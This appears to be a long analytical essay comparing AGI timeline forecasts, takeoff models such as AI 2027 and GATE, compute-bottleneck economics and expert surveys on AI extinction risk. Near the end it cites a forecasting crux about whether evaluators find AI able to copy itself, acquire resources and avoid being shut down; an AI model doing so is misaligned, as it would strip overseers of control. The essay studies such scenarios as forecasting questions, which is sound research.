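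Kokotajlo and Lifland made mostly the same changes. Both switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5. Only Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also decided that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

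If the wait for the automated coder shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, we can roughly estimate how much each change mattered. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's wait was nearly 4 years and Lifland's was about 6. Their doubling times fell by 27% and 18% respectively, which shortens each wait by about 1.1 years. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which at 4 months each shortens Kokotajlo's wait by another half a year. The two reductions together account for his whole revision, and the shorter doubling time alone accounts for about two-thirds of Lifland's. The full model is more complicated, but it seems likely that most of the movement in both forecasts came from the same change to the same trend.

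In the update, the team also gave a little weight to the opinions of some researchers it respects at AI companies, who expected automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

### Why good forecasters would move together

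If METR's trend is a poor guide to automating real work, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. But the fact that they moved together doesn't prove they share this error, because forecasters who follow the same news should move together anyway.

Suppose Kokotajlo gives an event a 50% chance and Lifland gives it 25%. They then see a result that both consider three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply his odds by three. Kokotajlo goes from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and Lifland from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Both have moved 25 points the same way, and they are still 25 points apart. A constant gap is therefore no sign that they are copying each other or that either is ignoring the evidence.

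Both forecasters accept the factor of three, so an error in it would affect them both. If the result was equally likely either way, neither should have changed their estimate, and both estimates are now 25 percentage points too high. Their continuing disagreement would not reveal the mistake, because they started from different estimates but read the evidence the same way.

A better test is whether forecasters who rely on other evidence also revised their forecasts. Cotra did, but the same METR measurements had contradicted her January forecast of time horizons. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a more independent example from her. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of AI-proved theorems, she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, she found the result more ambiguous. Metaculus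 users hardly changed their forecast. Their median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it at February 2033 in early September. Either they were slow to react to real progress, or they doubted that progress in coding is strong evidence about AGI.

### Three methods in August 2026

By August, the team had become less satisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will be reached. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the AI Futures Project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

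In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an automated coder corresponds to 20. Getting there requires log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, which at his estimate of 5 months each would take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The team's adjusted reading of staff surveys at Anthropic gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months, ending in November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra was also deferring to Greenblatt by 2025. Greenblatt had influenced Kokotajlo before, in a conversation in August 2025, after which Kokotajlo gave a median of late 2029. If Greenblatt is wrong about the pace, his error affects forecasters at two organisations who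 appear to disagree with each other.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became somewhat more confident. He had guessed the settings without working out what they implied, which supports his claim of independence. But he guessed the settings for all three, and the full forecasts use the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people's separate forecasts would be. The team acknowledges that its existing views may have unconsciously biased its choices, and that Lifland saw results from the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. A reader added that revenue can keep rising through adoption and financing even if AI's abilities stop improving.

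The August forecasts predicted slightly earlier dates than April's, and progress seemed to be running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from roughly 65% in the spring. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now November 2028, according to a reader who quoted his figures in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. His median had therefore moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back in sixteen months. Part of the latest shift may come from a change in the question. The team now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Previously, it had not decided whether to allow for such delays.

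Brendan Halstead, a third member of the team, published his first full forecast in the same update. His model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, adjusting toward later dates as Lifland had.

Readers disagreed about what to make of colleagues who publish different forecasts side by side. One found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland had failed to persuade each other, and said this made their work less convincing. Another thought it interesting that people with similar information could reach such different conclusions. The second reader seems closer to the truth. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had settled on one date, they would have hidden a real disagreement about how far to trust the model, without improving the evidence.

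### Scott Alexander chooses between them

In June 2026, Scott Alexander put his median for AGI at 2034 and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He says in *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He agrees with Lifland more often in conversation, and can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computation won't slow progress in algorithms. He also admits to "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning a reluctance to stray far from what most people expect.

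Alexander's date of 2034 is close to Lifland's AGI median of about mid-2033, as expected if he got it largely from Lifland. Someone who counted both as independent forecasts would be counting much of Lifland's opinion twice. Alexander calls Epoch AI the smartest group with late timelines, but says he can't work out why its researchers don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly soon. His best guess was that they think AI will spread slowly through the economy, but he then added a note that someone at Epoch AI had told him this was wrong. So he gives much more weight to a team he has worked with, whose reasoning he knows well, than to Epoch AI, whose reasoning he hasn't yet understood. That is reasonable for one person, but if many readers do the same, the more familiar argument will gain followers whether or not it is better.

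### Comparing the dates

The two groups' medians can't be compared directly, because an AI company could replace its programmers years before the economy grew any faster.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil | Economic growth above 5% a year | March 2025 | About 2060 |
| Barnett | Economic growth above 5% a year | March 2025 | 2035–2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 |
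| Lifland | Automated coder | December 2025 | Early to mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | April 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | June 2026 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | August 2026 | November 2028, if nothing slows AI down |

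Alexander's forecast helps connect the two kinds of milestone. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, and economic growth takes off in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Barnett's forecast of faster growth by 2035 to 2040 is at least as early. On growth, then, Barnett, the Epoch AI researcher with short timelines, was close to Alexander, who mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and about twenty years or more from Barnett's own colleague at Epoch AI.

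Erdil's forecast is far from the others even on a similar milestone. He expected AI that can do remote jobs around 2055, roughly twenty years after Alexander's and Lifland's dates for AGI and more than twenty-five after Kokotajlo's. His forecast and Barnett's are also the oldest in the table. Without Erdil's forecast, the medians for AI that can do most intellectual work range only from 2028 to 2034.

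## The dispute over compute as a limit on takeoff

Two forecasters who expect AI to take over coding in the same year can still disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow. The AI Futures Project thinks it might take only a year or two, because AI that does AI research would keep producing better versions of itself. Several authors linked to Epoch AI doubt that this could go so fast, because AI research needs experiments that run on chips, and a company can copy software much faster than it can acquire chips.

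### From automated coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the takeoff in *AI 2027*. They assume that March 2027 brings a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as a leading company's best coder but faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. They then hold training compute fixed and estimate how long better software alone would take to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. If progress keeps accelerating under these conditions, it is a software intelligence explosion.

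For each stage, the forecasters guess how long human researchers would take to reach the next one without AI's help, and how many times faster AI would make software research.

| Stage | Human-only time to next stage | Speed-up from AI | Forecast time to next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no wait) | 5 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 0.3 years |
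| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 times | – |

Each stage is much harder than the last, but research speeds up enough to compensate. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at five times normal speed, but the forecast is under four months because the speed-up rises towards 25 along the way. The last stage would take humans 95 years, and AI is forecast to finish it in about two months. The median for the whole takeoff is about a year, but the uncertainty is enormous, and at least a tenth of the simulations don't reach superintelligence by 2100.

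Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a shortage of compute. They estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Even the fivefold speedup depends on using chips more cleverly, which a company could do by giving them all to the most promising project for a while, running smaller experiments and stopping failing ones early.

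Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls for the superhuman researcher. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so research would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times faster. They raised this to 26 to account for having more and better researchers, with less variety among them. An adjusted survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24. Multiplying the separate improvements together, as they had done for the superhuman coder, gave 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this counts against their estimate for the coder too.

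The AI Futures Project's revised model lets compute grow and separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them. Lifland told AXRP that in this model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times. Taste has more potential, because a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each unit of compute. Lifland therefore expects any very fast explosion to come mostly from taste. The case for a fast takeoff thus relies heavily on how quickly AI's taste improves as models become more capable, which he says essentially nobody has publicly studied. He estimates a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence, with roughly a 20% chance that it takes more than ten.

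### Can better software make up for scarce chips?

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect compute to limit how fast AI can improve, and factories and regulation to limit how fast it can change the economy. They expect a takeoff lasting decades, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories) and uses the new chips to get smarter still. The post responds to the compute argument by saying that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. It attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to better algorithms.

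Better algorithms may also loosen the limit on experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that they have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run more and more experiments on the same chips. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test, so a company might run many small experiments and still miss the discoveries that matter for its largest models.

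*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* bases the bottleneck objection on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If half of a job is coding and the other half is waiting for experiments, infinitely fast coding only makes the job twice as fast. In the comments, an *AI 2027* author replied that the key skill is research taste, which he expects to carry over fairly well between research areas.

### What a doubling of research achieves

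How much software progress can speed itself up depends partly on the returns to research, usually written r. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when software needs half the compute to do the same thing.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

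*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r in two ways. The first measures research effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty extends well below 1. The second uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort a little more than tripled each year. The efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 0.96.

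These estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute stops growing and two-thirds of research effort depends on it, the effective return falls to a third of the estimated r. An r of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all of their estimates fall below 1, the threshold for an explosion. The original r would have to be above 3 to produce one.

Ho and Whitfill don't consider this a refutation. Their count of OpenAI's inputs leaves out academic research that the company used, which probably makes r look too low. Economists designed the underlying model for economies whose research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and it doesn't limit how much research can go on at once. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. (It would be wrong to call their doubts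 Epoch AI's official position, since essays in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter represent only their authors' views.)

Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations imply returns of 2.3 to 4, but they measure something slightly different because they count doublings in the value of AI's research labour. That value can rise because a company runs more copies or because each copy is smarter, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a lot from smarter copies. Ho and Whitfill agree that intelligence matters, and say that infinite copies of GPT-2 would hardly change the world, but they don't know how to convert extra intelligence into extra research.

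### How well research labour replaces compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output with equal weights on compute K and labour L is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 at σ = 0.8 (ρ = −0.25).

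| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 | Output at σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

Output here means the pace of research, so a ceiling of 16 would still allow a good deal of progress. Simply adding the medians for the three stages in *Takeoff Forecast* gives 118 years of human work, which would take 7.4 years at 16 times normal speed and 59 years at twice normal speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, which puts the ceiling near 30 and would shorten the time to about four years. A modest change in the elasticity therefore makes the difference between a takeoff lasting decades and one lasting a few years.

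All these ceilings are far below the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 in *Takeoff Forecast*. Research taste could explain the difference, because the AI Futures Project treats it as a multiplier on compute. If better taste makes every experiment ten times as informative, the effect is the same as having ten times the compute, and the ceilings of 2 and 16 rise to 20 and 160. If taste is treated as just another kind of labour, the ceilings don't change. How taste is modelled may matter more than the exact elasticity.

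Data on AI companies hasn't settled the elasticity either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute were substitutes, which would mean no ceiling. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI systems, gave the opposite result.

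A similar disagreement came up in a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's post. One objection to the ceilings was that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This argument is strong if experiments of any size are useful, but weaker if they must be nearly as large as the biggest models, because experiments of that size have become more expensive as the models have grown.

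Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted polls imply that people thinking 30 times faster would do research about 7 times faster. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute implies a speedup of only about 3 times, since the cube root of 30 is 3.1. This large difference between the two camps comes from guesses about a single number.

### GATE and the route through the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a different way for AI to accelerate. The model has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. In the second, more effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of the economy's tasks and run more digital workers on each. The third calculates the resulting economic output and how much of it goes back into AI.

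Compute is scarce in GATE too, but the economy responds by making more of it. Rapid expansion is expensive, and energy supply and the heat from computation can also limit it. The economy can invest in software research as well as chips. By contrast, *Takeoff Forecast* holds the supply of chips fixed and follows a single company's research.

GATE isn't an especially cautious model. It assumes a planner who invests to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, and its basic version lets the planner foresee how AI will develop. The paper says that adding uncertainty would probably slow investment and automation. It also lists serious omissions. The model ignores the supply and quality of data, assumes a fixed set of tasks and leaves out productivity growth from technology other than AI.

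### Feedback loops in 2026

The most detailed attempt to measure the feedback from AI to AI research is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if neither human research staff nor compute grew. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

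The calculation assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. Judging from past models, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point therefore requires about 15% more software efficiency, and so about 15% more research effort. If each new point makes research at least 15% more productive, that is enough to produce the next point, and the acceleration sustains itself.

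To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

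This is good evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but it depends on the same uncertain return to research. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate. The paper also lists a newer estimate, a tenfold rise per year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If software efficiency rose tenfold while research effort tripled, the return would be 2.1, and each point would need to add only about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough, but a true gain of 4% would not. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

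An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had made research 1.6 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16, the average gain would still be about 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the rate has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that improvements could begin to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without such amplification, for example if companies buy more chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed therefore doesn't settle whether amplification has begun, even though METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

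There is also some new evidence on research taste from Anthropic, which compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This supports Lifland's expectation that taste will improve, but a higher win rate doesn't show how much more a company would learn from each experiment.

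Other evidence favours the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software for training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on companies using more compute. As an extreme case, suppose AI's ability equals compute multiplied by either compute or software quality, whichever is lower. With compute stuck at 100, ability could not exceed 10,000, however good the software became. An appendix to the paper suggests that researchers instead concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected companies to keep buying more chips, which would weaken the sceptics' case.

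These studies have overlapping authors. Whitfill, who works at METR, co-wrote the 2026 paper and the two earlier studies, and Wu worked on two of the three. Philip Trammell, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, is affiliated with both Stanford and Epoch AI. Most of that paper's nine authors hold university posts, so it brings in economists from outside the usual forecasting groups, but it isn't a fully independent check on the Epoch-linked view.

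### Do they disagree about numbers or about the model?

On whether software can improve itself explosively, the two sides use much the same model. In Lifland's description, M is how many orders of magnitude of extra research effort a company gets from one order of magnitude of software efficiency. Beta is how many orders of magnitude of accumulated research it takes to gain one order of magnitude of software efficiency. An explosion happens if M is greater than beta. Since beta is simply 1/r, this means

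M × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill use the same condition, with M equal to one-third if compute is fixed. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also fits it. Multiplying 9% per point by 6.5 points gives an M of about 0.56, below the 1 they would need. The two values needn't agree, because Ho and Whitfill describe fully automated research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe today's partial automation. But changing M or r in either model could lead to the other side's conclusion.

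A LessWrong exchange about *AI 2027* shows why some critics still see this as a dispute about frameworks. One critic said that forecasters would now do better to test their basic assumptions than to adjust the numbers, because assumptions such as the software intelligence explosion and the idea that AI could massively expand chip production "overdetermine the conclusion". An *AI 2027* author sympathised with rejecting a whole framework, and said he felt somewhat the same about other people's work, particularly GATE. But he denied that his team's model assumes an explosion, since many of its simulations don't contain one and users can enter numbers that make one unlikely.

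He was right about that, but the critic still had a point. *Takeoff Forecast* can produce a slow takeoff only when software research becomes too difficult, because it doesn't let companies acquire more training compute. The simulations that run past 2100 therefore don't represent the sceptics' gradual takeoff, in which a growing economy keeps supplying new chips. The revised model represents that scenario better because it lets compute grow.

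GATE has the opposite gap. It describes how the economy pays for more compute, but it combines all algorithmic progress into one quantity, so changing its parameter values wouldn't add research taste as a separate skill that lets a company get much more from the same chips.

The two mechanisms are compatible despite these gaps. When Cunningham and colleagues add economic feedback to their model, the software loop and the economic loops count towards the same threshold. If the software loop supplies 0.56, economic loops worth another 0.44 would bring the total to 1, which is enough to make AI progress accelerate. They haven't yet measured the economic loops and expect the larger ones to be slower. But an AI company that spends its revenue on more chips is already part of such a loop, so takeoff could begin even if neither side's favoured mechanism is strong enough alone.

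Both sides also share a premise that could mislead them. The AI Futures Project and GATE treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. If some algorithms work well only on very large models, better software can't fully replace missing chips, and treating the two as equivalent overstates what software can do when compute is limited. GATE mentions this weakness, but the two sides could argue at length over r and the elasticity of substitution without addressing it.

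### Growth after full automation

In both models, AI removes the limit that human labour sets on growth. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion of 2027 leads to an industrial explosion in 2028, when robots build factories that make more robots. In GATE, the economy can produce more digital workers by investing in compute, and their output pays for more investment. Hanson makes much the same argument about factories.

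GATE lets users add a fixed resource such as land, which could limit growth even after AI has automated all labour. Political resistance could hold growth back sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

They also describe a possible outcome in which AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, and remains much weaker at messier jobs. Software progress could then accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly. The AI Futures Project would be right about the research loop but wrong about the robots it expects to follow. GATE would not predict this outcome either, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of task when it calculates how much of the economy AI can automate.

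## Disagreement inside the community compared with disagreement outside it

Kokotajlo's latest median for AGI is November 2028, while Erdil expected AI that can do remote jobs in about 2055. Whether 27 years is a wide gap depends on how much other informed people disagree.

Dates and risks need separate comparisons, because people can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it, as Barnett did.

### When outsiders expect AGI

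The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, and the question resolves only when most panellists agree that AGI exists.

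The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which most published medians don't. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't gives a fairer comparison:

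| Year | Experts' chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 measure how uncertain a typical expert is, not how far apart the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's earlier questions. If the same is true of AGI, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts also span roughly 26 years.

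The community's range looks narrower. Its 27 years are about as wide as the middle half of the panel, but they are the full range of four people (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and Erdil), one of whom is well known for disagreeing with the others. The panel's full range must be wider than its middle half. (Hanson would widen the community's range enormously, but his forecast is several years old and his membership is doubtful.)

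The gap between the two groups seems more important than the spread of dates within either. The middle of the community's four dates is about 2033, which is 17 years before the experts' conditional median and about 24 years before the adjusted one. Some of the gap comes from the panel's stricter definition. But if both groups were forecasting the same milestone and their central dates were still 17 years apart, at least one of those dates would be wrong by eight years or more.

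The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that forecasters outside the community may account for some of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, and even at a year per doubling it would do so in 2027. The experts' date therefore implies a sharp slowdown. They may have good reasons to expect one, but their forecast already looks cautious.

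Outsiders have also moved toward the community's view. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel is an imperfect stand-in for outsiders because its policy experts include people from Epoch AI. If those people have shorter timelines than the rest of the panel, the gap between the community and outsiders is larger than these figures suggest.

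### How outsiders rate the risk

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the risk of extinction as well as AI progress. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The AI experts differed far more among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. At least a quarter of the experts therefore gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster.

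The experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of experts across all fields and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This fits the idea that the community raises people's estimates, but it is weak evidence, because attending a meetup is a slight tie and people who already worried about extinction had more reason to go. It would be more useful to compare AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't.

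Forecasters who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Their view of AI risk may come partly from a general sense of how dangerous the world is, since their knowledge of AI can't easily explain why they also worry more about nuclear weapons.

Question wording and background material can also create a shared error. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the participants' background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. If such a list moves everyone's estimates towards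 5%, they share an error even if they have never met. It can't have moved the superforecasters' estimates very far, though, because their median was so low.

### Eight weeks of arguing

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Some readers thought this was because the two sides hadn't talked enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

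The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with careful reasoning. The researchers also sought 11 concerned participants, people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI, including people from Epoch AI.

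The concerned group is therefore a reasonable sample of the worried part of the rationalist-linked community. But because the researchers chose both groups for their opinions, the gap between them doesn't measure how far the community's views are from everyone else's. The project is more useful for learning what the two groups disagree about and whether discussion closes the gap.

The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most also questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

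| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economic growth above 15% in any year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
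| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the arguments may not have been the cause. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

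Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so few people changed their views. In a survey at the end, each side's list of its opponents' best arguments was similar to the opponents' own list. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

### What would change their minds?

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events whose outcome would change people's estimates. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four questions. The best crux for bringing the groups' estimates together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

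METR's finding would not bring the two sides much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, the gap widens to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant becomes more worried and the sceptic hardly moves. If METR doesn't find them, the concerned participant becomes less worried and the gap narrows to about 19 points. The pair's combined probability of a positive finding was 22%, so on average the gap would be between 21 and 22 points, about 5% smaller than before.

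This is partly because a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers also didn't ask what would happen if several cruxes came out the same way, which might shift forecasts further.

The groups responded differently to another proposed crux, which was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. The concerned group ranked this among the most informative questions in the project, so its members were prepared to change their estimates substantially based on the views of a few prominent people in their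 own field.

The rationalist-linked forecasters thought they would learn a lot from their own peers changing their minds, which is good evidence of the deference that worries people on LessWrong. But superforecasters thought the same about their own peers. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that people expect trusted peers to have seen surprising new evidence than that they follow the group for its own sake.

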